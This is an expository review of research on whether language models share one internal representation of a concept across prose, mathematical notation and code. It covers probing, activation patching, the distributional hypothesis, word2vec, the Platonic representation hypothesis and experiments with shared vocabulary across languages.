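# How language models link concepts across mathematics, code and prose

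## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how text continues. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, such as textbooks, scientific papers, program code, software documentation and conversations. Many ideas occur in several of these kinds of text and look different in each. For example, a school textbook refers to "the remainder when 47 is divided by 7", a number theorist writes 47 ≡ 5 (mod 7), and a Python programmer types `47 % 7`. Current models can handle all three. One explanation is that training builds a single internal representation of the idea, that shared names and words help to connect the sources, and that this is why models are so good at recalling named theorems, algorithms and programming patterns. Each of these claims could be true or false separately, and testing them requires some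 terms.

An idea's *surface form* is the particular string or notation in which it appears. The *concept* is what surface forms with the same meaning have in common. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) presents problems such as "What is 47 mod 7?" in prose, mathematical notation and Python. Such forms seldom match perfectly. A congruence states only that two numbers differ by a multiple of 7, so 47 ≡ 12 (mod 7) is as true as 47 ≡ 5 (mod 7), whereas a remainder has to lie between 0 and 6. Programming languages also differ in how they handle negative numbers, so `-47 % 7` gives 2 in Python and −5 in C. A fair test needs cases where the forms do mean the same thing.

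### From text to prediction

Before a model processes any text, a small program called the tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. Different models split text differently. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose models from the Llama 3 family because their tokenizers have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. In those models, 47 is therefore the same token in the textbook, the congruence and the program.

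Each token has its own row in a large table of numbers that the model learned during training. That row is the token's *embedding*, and it does not depend on the surrounding text. The embeddings then pass through a stack of *layers*. Every layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both parts as adding to a running total:

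hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention's output + feedforward network's output

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a model computes for one token position after a given layer. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) counts the embedding as layer 0, so a ten-token text in a model with 32 layers has 10 × 33 = 330 hidden states. The five models that Yuan and Su examine have between 28 and 48 layers, and each hidden state contains 1,600 to 4,096 numbers.

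After the last layer, a final matrix (the *unembedding*) turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, *P*(next token | all tokens so far). Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective has no term for remainders and does not require the model to treat prose and code alike.

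After "the remainder when 47 is divided by 7 is", a competent model should put most of its probability on 5, and likewise after `47 % 7 ==`. In the congruence 47 ≡ 5 (mod 7), however, the modulus comes after the 5. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the modulus is not yet available when the model predicts the 5, and almost any number could follow. The hidden state at the closing bracket is the first that can draw on the whole expression, which is one reason researchers often use the last token's hidden state to represent an entire expression. The other common choice is to average the hidden states over the tokens of the model's response, and the two methods may give different results.

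### A concept and its name

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Its example is "bank", a single word for two concepts, the financial institution and the side of a river. The reverse case, one concept with several words, matters most here. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) writes concepts in capitals, so MILL is the concept and "moulin" is its expression in French. The concept of a remainder can be expressed as "remainder", "modulo", "mod" or `%`, though `%` also means "per cent".

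A *named idea* is a concept with a conventional name, such as Bayes' theorem or binary search. The name is also a surface form, though an unusual one. It appears almost unchanged in statistics textbooks, software documentation and forum posts, but the word "Bayes" contains no hint of conditional probability. A model has to learn the link between the name and the formula from text that connects them.

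A model can produce a concept's name without being able to apply the concept, or apply the concept without using its name. It might complete "Bayes'" with "theorem" and print the formula, then fail to apply it to a medical test that isn't labelled as a Bayes problem. Or it might write a program that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, without relying on the words "binary search". So a correct answer to a question that contains the name is weak evidence that the model has the concept.

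### Three claims

The account comes apart into these claims:

1. One internal representation serves several surface forms of a concept (the sharing claim).
2. The representation forms partly because the same words, names and symbols recur with the same meaning in different kinds of text (the vocabulary claim).
3. The representation explains why models recall named ideas so well (the recall claim).

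In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose a claim similar to the sharing claim for languages, code, arithmetic and images. The sharing claim does not require identical hidden states in every layer. Early layers have to process different input tokens and late layers have to produce different output tokens, so sharing is most likely in the middle layers. It may occupy only a small part of the hidden state, with much of the rest specific to prose or code.

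The vocabulary claim concerns how the representation came about, since two models could develop the same representation in different ways. The proposed explanation is that models learn the links from text that uses several forms side by side. For example, a programming manual might explain `%` with the word "remainder" and a textbook might introduce "mod" with the same word, so no single document has to contain all three. Theories about which words tend to appear near one another, known as co-occurrence, give a reason to expect such links. The word "partly" makes the claim harder to refute because it allows for a little sharing without any common words.

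*Recall* means producing a fact from what the model learned in training, without looking it up. Stating Bayes' theorem is recall, whereas working out 47 mod 7 is mostly calculation, although a model may have memorised some small cases. Evidence that a model uses the same calculation in prose and code is therefore not enough to show that it recalls theorems the same way in both.

The vocabulary and recall claims both presuppose the sharing claim, but neither follows from it. A model's shared representation of remainders could come entirely from the regularities of arithmetic, and the same model could recite Bayes' theorem without using any shared representation.

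### Information a model holds and information it uses

A *shared representation* is a pattern in hidden states that is similar for one concept in different surface forms and that the model uses. Use is harder to establish than similarity because hidden states hold a great deal of information, and some of it, as Barez and colleagues point out, may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example of how to test for use. Suppose the hidden state for "these" appears to record that the word is plural. If changing that record to singular makes "apple" a more likely continuation than "apples", the model was using it.

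Researchers have three basic tools for such questions.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. They could train one on prose to tell remainder problems from quotient problems, then test it on code. If it worked, that would mean the hidden states for prose and code contain similar information.

*Patching* replaces part of a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding part from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a guide to the method. Suppose a model is about to complete `47 % 7 ==` and receives part of the hidden state from a run on "the remainder when 50 is divided by 7". If its answer changes from 5 to 1, that part carried something the code answer depends on.

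*Steering* adds a chosen direction *v* to a hidden state *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common way to find *v* is to take the average hidden state for one kind of text, such as passages about remainders, and subtract the average for another, such as passages about quotients.

A probe by itself can show only that information is available, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) raised this objection and proposed deleting the information from the hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a probe can also reach a high score by memorising word identities, so what seems to be a detector for the concept of a remainder may be a detector for the word "remainder". To guard against this, researchers usually run a control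 task. They give every word a random label, train another probe on those labels, and credit the concept only with the margin by which the real probe does better.

Similarity between hidden states can also mislead. The three expressions for the remainder all contain 47 and 7, and shared tokens can make hidden states similar even without a shared concept. A better test compares `47 % 7` with both the prose version, which shares its meaning, and `47 // 7`, which shares nearly all its tokens but is the Python expression for the quotient, 6.

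Interventions have weaknesses too. If deleting some information changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Steering can alter several things at once. A patch in a late layer may transfer only a finished answer rather than something more general. Researchers can check this by patching from a sentence that calls for the word "one" into a program that calls for the digit `5`. If the model still continues with `5`, the patch has had no visible effect. If it continues with "one", the patch has moved a word, and if it continues with `1`, the patch has moved something closer to the number itself.

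### Rival explanations and their predictions

The simplest alternative to the sharing claim is that a model represents concepts separately for each kind of text. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) distinguishes, for natural languages, between a representation of a fact that is specific to one language and a unified representation that serves them all. Prose, mathematics and code could likewise have separate representations, and given enough of each, a model might in effect learn the concept of a remainder three times. Its answers would agree, but *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) argues that agreement between answers does not imply a common representation.

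String matching is mainly an alternative explanation to the recall claim. The words "Bayes' theorem" precede the same formula in many documents, so a model that has learned which tokens follow which can reproduce the formula without representing what it is about. Even a model that has a shared representation and uses it for other things could produce the formula this way.

Convergence is a different kind of rival because it accepts the sharing claim and disputes only the vocabulary claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat images and texts as projections of one underlying reality, and argue that models which represent either kind of data well will come to have similar representations. One of their reasons is that each additional task a model must perform leaves fewer representations that work for all of its tasks. They are writing about separate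 models, but the reasoning extends to a single model trained on several kinds of text. Division obeys the same rules in a textbook and in a program, so a representation that helps to predict one should help to predict the other, even if the two share no words. This view does not require strong philosophical assumptions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a modest reading in which models merely come to share a statistical model of the structure that generates their observations.

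"Removing the name" can mean removing it from the question or from the training text, and the two tests bear on different claims. The predictions are roughly these:

| Explanation | Name absent from the question | Name absent from the training text | Notation changed | Hidden state swapped between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation, helped by shared words | A description or formula still brings out the facts, if less reliably | Sharing is weaker or takes longer to form | Knowledge carries over to any notation the model can parse | The content changes and the output keeps its own notation |
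| Separate stores | Success depends on what that one kind of text taught | Little change, since the name joined nothing | Facts from one kind of text may be missing in another | The output is garbled, or does not change in the expected way |
| String matching | Recall fails even when the description is sufficient | Recall by that name disappears | Recall fails when the new string is rare | The swap works only between inputs that share the string |
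| Convergence from common structure | A description or formula still brings out the facts | Sharing forms anyway | Knowledge carries over to any notation the model can parse | The content changes and the output keeps its own notation |

Convergence and the vocabulary claim differ only in the training column. Researchers can't tell from a finished model's hidden states alone why those states became similar. To find out, they have to train models on texts with and without the common words.

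A failure after a change of notation is also easy to over-interpret. Naganna and colleagues ask whether a model that solves a problem in one form but not another has distinct circuits for the two forms, or one shared circuit in a different state. The model may also have failed to parse the new notation, before using any shared representation. Swapping or averaging hidden states can help distinguish these cases. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) explains the logic for translation. If a model represents a concept separately from language, averaging the hidden states for that concept across several languages should preserve the concept. If concept and language are entangled, the averaged states should interfere with one another.

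The explanations can also hold for different concepts in the same model. Remainders appear in mathematics, code and prose, so the model might well have a shared representation of them, but it could represent a theorem as little more than a string if the training documents mention it mostly by name.

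## Why learning to predict mixed text could link related words

The vocabulary claim rests on an idea from 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with different meanings also occur in different surroundings. This became the *distributional hypothesis*, which Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, summarise as the view that "words in similar contexts have similar meanings". A word's context is usually the few words on either side of it. Someone who doesn't know the word "modulo" can learn a good deal about it from repeatedly seeing it near "remainder" and "divisible".

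A program can learn to predict text by representing each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Suppose it has to guess which words occur near "modulo" and which occur near `%`. If the right answers are mostly the same, giving the two words similar vectors improves both sets of guesses, because what the program learns about one then helps with the other.

### What word2vec learns

Raw counts are a poor guide to which words belong together, since "the" occurs near almost everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word *w* and a context word *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

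PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ]

It is zero when the two words are independent and positive when they attract each other.

Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns word vectors from text without computing PMI. In the version that Levy and Goldberg analyse, every word has one vector as a word and another as a context. For each real word-context pair from the text, the program draws *k* fake pairs with random context words. It then estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*c*)), where *w*·*c* is the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector. The estimated odds that the pair is real are therefore e^(*w*·*c*).

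The best odds follow from counting. If the text contains *N* pairs in total, a given pair turns up #(*w*, *c*) times as a real one and, on average, *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / *N* times as a fake. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives Levy and Goldberg's result:

*w*·*c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

If two words have the same PMI with every context word, their vectors must therefore have the same dot product with every context vector. The two words must then have the same vector, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

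The result is exact only when the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. With *k* = 1 on English Wikipedia, word2vec missed the best possible value of its objective by 31 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7 per cent at 1,000. Levy and Goldberg also knew of no formal proof that the method maximises the dot products between similar words, though experiments show that it brings such words together in practice.

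### A worked example

These invented counts record how often three expressions occur near four context words:

| | remainder | divisible | loop | area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modulo | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| `%` | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| integral | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. The row for "modulo" has length 10 and the row for `%` has length √77 ≈ 8.77, so

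cos(modulo, `%`) = (8×6 + 6×4) / (10 × 8.77) ≈ 0.82

"Modulo" and "integral" have no context word in common, so their cosine is 0.

If we replace the counts with PMI and set negative values and unseen pairs to zero, the cosine of "modulo" and `%` drops to 0.13. Two of the three rows are about remainders, so "remainder" is not distinctive in this table, whereas "loop" distinguishes `%`. If we then add 961 pairs made up of other words, for a total of 1,000, "remainder" becomes a rare word that appears unusually often with both expressions, and the cosine rises to 0.76. Technical terms that are rare elsewhere should therefore connect texts better than everyday words do.

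Next, suppose programmers write "leftover" instead of "remainder" and "splits" instead of "divisible". The row for `%` still has a 5 under "loop", but its 6 and 4 move to two new columns where "modulo" has zeros. The cosine of "modulo" and `%` is now 0, although their meanings haven't changed.

Texts that use both sets of words can restore the link. If a manual uses `%` near "remainder" twice, the `%` row gets a 2 in the "remainder" column. The row's length is then exactly 9, and the cosine rises to 16/90 ≈ 0.18.

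The other way works even if `%` never occurs near "remainder". Suppose that in school worksheets containing neither "modulo" nor `%`, "remainder" occurs three times near "divide" and four times near "share", while "leftover" occurs four times near "divide" and three times near "share". The cosine of "remainder" and "leftover" is then (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. If a match between these two words counts as 0.96 of a full match, and so does a match between "divisible" and "splits", the similarity of "modulo" and `%` is 0.96 × 0.82 ≈ 0.79.

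### Links through words that never meet

The psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais estimated how much such indirect evidence contributes in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997). Their method, *latent semantic analysis*, takes a table of words and the encyclopedia passages they occur in, and compresses it to about 300 dimensions using singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. Compression discards small differences in how words are used, so two words can end up close together without ever sharing a passage. On multiple-choice synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, the method scored about 64 per cent, roughly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Landauer and Dumais varied how many passages contained the tested words and how many did not, and estimated that about three quarters of the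 word knowledge gained from a passage concerned words that were not in it. That estimate comes from encyclopedia prose and may not hold for formulas and programs.

A few shared terms can connect separate bodies of research. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on fish oil reported lower blood viscosity and less platelet clumping, while papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, reported that both were abnormally high in patients. The two literatures hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, and a small clinical trial later found that it benefited some of them. The shared terms linked the two literatures because they meant the same thing in both, though a human reader still had to draw the inference. A sign like `%`, which means "per cent" in most prose but has other meanings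 in code, can link unrelated texts.

The closest thing to a direct test of the indirect route uses the months of the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends on the interval between them, and proved that this pattern arranges their word vectors in a circle. They then removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The circle survived, provided that the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They argue that the time of year affects the use of many other words, as one would expect of "snow" or "harvest", and that these words still put the months in order. An obscure theorem, however, may have only a few words that link it to other kinds of text.

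### Common structure without common words

The rival view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that the links could form without any of these bridges. Huh and colleagues support it with an argument about an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events, each with its own unique image and unique caption. Suppose one program learns to distinguish pairs of images that occur close together in time from random pairs. Like word2vec, it will arrive at vectors whose dot products equal PMI, up to a constant. A program that learns from captions in the same way will do so too. Since captions and images are different labels for the same events, the PMI of two captions equals the PMI of the two corresponding images. The two programs therefore learn the same pattern of similarities, even though their data have no symbols in common.

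The same would hold for prose and code if every prose word had exactly one counterpart in code. Even then, a single model would not necessarily place "modulo" near `%`. Rotating all the code vectors together leaves every dot product among them unchanged, so the prose and code vectors can have the same pattern of dot products and still point in unrelated directions. Something else has to align them, and a preference for simplicity might do so. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple solutions, and sharing one mechanism for division between prose and code is simpler than having two. Whether this preference is strong enough has to be tested empirically.

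The evidence that separate models converge on similar representations is limited. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pairs of images and captions, found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

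Critics have since challenged both the measurement and the interpretation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reviews several objections from 2025. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment depends on how much information the two kinds of data share, and two other groups found that models can behave alike even when their internal representations differ.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations, and that picking the best match among many layers inflates them further. To measure this inflation, they shuffled the pairs of images and captions and recomputed the scores. After correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall geometric similarity to vision models fell from 0.86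 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues dispute even that. When they enlarged the pool of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it fell far less for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. When they instead compared roughly the nearest one per cent of the pool, equivalent to ten neighbours out of 1,024, the agreement was stable at every pool size. In one of their illustrations, a vision model and a language model both group cars together, but the vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car.

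Coarse agreement isn't enough for technical concepts. A model that places `%` among words for division has not necessarily distinguished it from `//`, which gives the quotient. But prose and code are both text, often by the same authors and even in the same documents, so they may have more in common than captions and photographs do. Like captions and photographs, they don't match one-to-one, since many programs can implement one description. These criticisms weaken the case for a general law of convergence more than the case for shared representations within one text model.

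There are also philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that their representations could not converge to the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that correlations cannot establish what a representation is about when several candidates vary together. For example, prose and code about remainders share both the rules of division and human habits of explaining them, so similar hidden states could reflect either.

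### Why concepts become directions

Theory also offers a reason why a model that represents a concept might represent it as a direction, as steering and many probes assume. The classic example is from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives such patterns from next-token prediction.

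They model text as the product of hidden yes-or-no variables, one for each concept. A context settles some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. The next token settles all of them. The language model assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each context *x* and a vector *g*(*y*) to each token *y*, and its probabilities are the softmax of their dot products. Comparing two tokens cancels the softmax's denominator:

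log [ *P*(king | *x*) / *P*(queen | *x*) ] = *f*(*x*) · ( *g*(king) − *g*(queen) )

If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts, then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with all those context vectors. The two differences must therefore be parallel within the space those vectors span.

Real text seldom meets that condition, so Jiang and colleagues also argue from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. When a context determines gender, the wrong word should have probability zero, which softmax can only approach as the dot products grow without limit. They prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent turns all the differences for one concept towards a single direction. In simulations with three to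 seven concepts, the average cosine between such differences was at least 0.97. In Meta's LLaMA-2, differences between contexts in two languages aligned better with the matching differences between tokens than with unrelated ones, though the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

This theory explains the shape of a representation but assumes that the representation is shared. It represents each context only by the concepts that context settles, so two contexts that settle the same concepts have the same vector by definition. The theory also assumes that no two tokens share all their concepts. "Modulo" and `%` would have to differ in at least one concept, such as prose versus code, and that concept would then have its own direction.

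The proofs are also limited to the last layer, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey also lists concepts that models don't represent as straight directions, including days and months, which form circles, and numbers in two-digit addition, which form spirals. How often words occur together seems to matter too. In two models, researchers found a direction linking countries to their capitals, which are often mentioned together, but none linking companies to their chief executives, which seldom are.

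Later theories derive more of these shapes, such as the circle of months, from word statistics. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words closer together in a tree of categories occur together more often. They prove that the main axes of the resulting word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They find the same order in the unembedding of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, and conclude that such hierarchies need no special mechanism.

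Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead assume that every hidden state is a combination of a few features from a long list, and prove that the list is essentially unique if the features combine freely enough. To test the theory, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such lists, on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched between collections, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a close relative of the technique behind latent semantic analysis. These comparisons used the same language model throughout and changed only the texts used to analyse it, so they support the claim that the features are stable, but provide little evidence about whether models trained on different texts would learn the same ones.

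### From word vectors to transformers

Part of the argument carries over almost unchanged to the output end of a transformer, the design current language models use. The dot product of the final hidden state and a token's row in the unembedding equals log *P*(token | context), plus a constant for that context. Tokens that are likely after the same contexts therefore tend to have similar rows, and contexts with the same likely next token tend to have similar final hidden states. However, contexts can have similar final hidden states without sharing a concept. For example, "the number of fingers on one hand is" has the same likely next token, 5, as the prose and Python versions of 47 mod 7.

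There is also some evidence that pairwise word statistics influence large models. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in a language model's hidden states as well as in word vectors. They cite earlier work in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns. Models could therefore first arrange concepts roughly by co-occurrence, then refine that arrangement later in training.

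Other parts of the argument are only an analogy. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) notes that older methods such as latent semantic analysis give each word a single fixed vector. The vector for `%` therefore has to combine its remainder and percentage meanings, whereas a transformer computes a new hidden state for every occurrence and can keep the two separate. A table of nearby words also barely distinguishes `47 % 7` from `7 % 47`, which contain the same tokens in a different order but have values of 5 and 7.

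To predict those values, a transformer has to do something that amounts to division, so unlike a table of word counts, it can benefit from reusing one calculation for both prose and code. No theorem yet shows that training produces this reuse in the middle layers.

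## Training experiments that vary the shared words and the sources

Most training experiments that test the vocabulary claim have used natural languages, because researchers can stop two languages from sharing a word without changing what the text means. For example, English and Spanish both contain "actor". If the Spanish occurrences get their own token, the model can learn that the two words are related only from the surrounding text.

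XNLI is a common test of the result. Researchers train a model further in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then test it on the same task in the second language, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

### Removing the words two languages share

Two studies from 2019 concluded that shared words hardly matter. Both used BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides instead of predicting what comes next. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created a "Fake-English" by shifting the numerical code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. It kept the grammar and meaning of English but shared no characters with any other language. A model trained on English and Spanish scored 72.3 per cent on the Spanish test, and one trained on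 Fake-English and Spanish scored 70.9. The drop was 0.7 points for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi.

Structure mattered far more. When K and colleagues also shuffled the words within each training sentence, the Russian score fell from 65.7 to 53.6. When they replaced the Russian text with random words in the right proportions, the score fell to 34.4, close to chance.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) removed the shared words by adding a language label to every token, which lowered scores by about one point on average across French, Russian and Chinese. Adding shared words, by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations, helped somewhat and raised the Chinese score from 68.3 to 72.1. Giving each language its own parameters in the first six of the model's eight layers had a much larger effect, lowering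 scores by 22.6 points. They suggest that different languages lead to similarly shaped representations, and that a model with limited capacity saves space by aligning them, which is close to the convergence view.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found almost the opposite. They trained 24 models that predict the next token, as current language models do, on English paired with six other languages. To separate useful overlap from accidental overlap, they used another multilingual model to compare how each shared token is used in the two languages, and ranked the tokens by similarity. "Actor" means the same in English and Spanish, whereas "pie" is Spanish for "foot". They then let the two languages share all of these tokens, only the more similar half, only the less similar half, or none. The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language, in per cent:

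| Second language | All shared | More similar half | Less similar half | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Removing all the overlap lowered scores in the other language by 12 to 34 points and left several models at about chance, although their English scores hardly changed. Most of the benefit of overlap came from the more similar tokens, even though they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the text. The less similar ones also helped, but in the four languages least related to English, sharing only those tokens made their hidden states more alike across the two languages than the hidden states of words that did correspond. Some alignment remained even with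 no shared tokens, since words with similar meanings still had slightly more similar hidden states than words without.

It isn't clear why the same test gives a loss of one point in BERT and up to 34 in the newer models. Kallini and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to differences in word frequency and in how finely tokenizers split words, both of which they held fixed. The studies also differ in training objective, training text and model size, and none trains both kinds of model on the same data. Kallini and colleagues' results are the better guide to current models, which, like theirs, predict from left to right.

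### Two copies of English

Real languages also differ in grammar and in what people write about. To remove those differences, several groups have trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and "apple" is number 500 in the first copy, it is number 500 + *V* in the second. The two copies have exactly the same structure, so a model should learn to share representations between them if common structure is enough.

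Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added paraphrases of each fact to the training text of each copy, aiming for 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 mentions, and afterwards asked multiple-choice questions. For questions in copy A, they fitted the equation

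accuracy = α + β_A × (mentions in A) + β_B × (mentions in B)

The score is 100 × β_B / β_A, averaged over both directions. It is 100 if reading a fact in the other copy helps as much as reading it in the same copy, and 0 if it doesn't help at all.

The score was −2.6 with 360 million parameters, which is zero within noise, and −1.5 with 7 billion. The model had still learned much the same pattern of similarities among the embeddings within each copy, but "apple" in one copy was no closer to "apple" in the other than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, the average similarity of matching tokens was 0.01, and it rose to 0.56 after the researchers applied a linear transformation fitted on other tokens. Theory allows this mismatch, and any bias toward simple solutions was too weak to correct it.

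Letting the copies share their most frequent tokens changed the result quickly:

| Vocabulary shared (%) | Running text covered (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 0.1 | 11 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 69 | 66.9 |
| 64 | 96 | 89.0 |

Half a per cent of this vocabulary is only about 330 tokens. The amount of text the tokens cover matters more than their number, since a different 8 per cent that covered 47 per cent of the text gave a score of 51.7 instead of 66.9. The tokens also have to mean the same thing in both copies. When Gaber and colleagues used the same token numbers in both copies but assigned them to different words, the score was again −2.6.

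In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) measured how much longer training takes with up to eight copies. With all eight, one of their small models needed five times as many training steps to reach the same prediction accuracy as with a single copy. Giving matching tokens identical embeddings at the start eliminated the extra steps, and in Gaber and colleagues' experiment the same change raised the score to 78.6. A shared solution therefore exists, but training from an ordinary random start doesn't reach it.

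Howe and Wingate also showed their models the same passage in two copies, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly, but with two copies this did not reduce the disadvantage. It helped only with eight copies, or with six when they also penalised large parameters heavily. This fits the idea that a shortage of capacity pushes a model towards sharing, though the shortage has to be severe.

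Grammar gives a similar result. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", not with the nearer "donkey". In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included such sentences, then on English text without them. When the first text was also English and used the same tokens, including these sentences raised accuracy on a later agreement test by 5.5 points. The gain was 0.8 points with separate tokens and 5.8 with 1,000 shared tokens. However, the researchers froze every layer except the embeddings during the second stage, and ordinary training may be more flexible.

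These experiments provide the strongest evidence for the vocabulary claim because they change only the tokens. The effect is smaller between real languages. Gaber and colleagues measured a score of 0.9 for English and Arabic. When they replaced every Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept Arabic grammar and word order, the score rose to 12.6. It was only 3.0 with a shuffled dictionary, and −0.3 when they spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters. Replacing Russian words with their English equivalents raised the score for Russian from 1.9 to 23.3. Shared words with the right meaning clearly helped, but most of the benefit of reading a fact in one language still did not transfer to the other.

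### Models trained apart

Results from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language with its own vocabulary, seem to point the other way. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of these models in 36 pairs. It scored each pair from 0 to 1 on how closely the two models agreed about which sentences are similar, regardless of the directions each model uses to represent them. The average score was 0.78 when sentences were paired with their translations and 0.17 when they were paired with the wrong translations. English made up at most 0.1 per cent of the non-English models' training text, so stray English passages are unlikely to explain the agreement.

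Zhou and colleagues then used about 4,000 translated sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model's hidden states onto the other's, for each pair of models and each layer. On held-out sentences, the nearest hidden state in the second model belonged to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time after rotation, compared with 0.2 per cent without rotation.

They then patched hidden states from one model into another. For example, they gave the English model the text "The capital of France is", took its hidden states at "France", rotated them, and inserted them into the German model at the name of a different country. A patch succeeded if it raised the probability of the donor's answer, in this case the French capital, by any amount, even if another answer remained more likely. Rotated patches from the English model succeeded 85 per cent of the time in the German model, compared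 with 98 per cent for patches from the German model itself and about 50 per cent for random noise. Across five target languages, the rotated patches succeeded 66 to 85 per cent of the time.

Without the rotation, the patches did worse than noise. Another study of Goldfish, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026), reports that patches steer predictions towards related meanings even without a learned mapping, most strongly in early and middle layers. The two results are hard to reconcile. It is unclear why separately trained models would use the same directions for the same concepts, unless perhaps they started from the same random weights.

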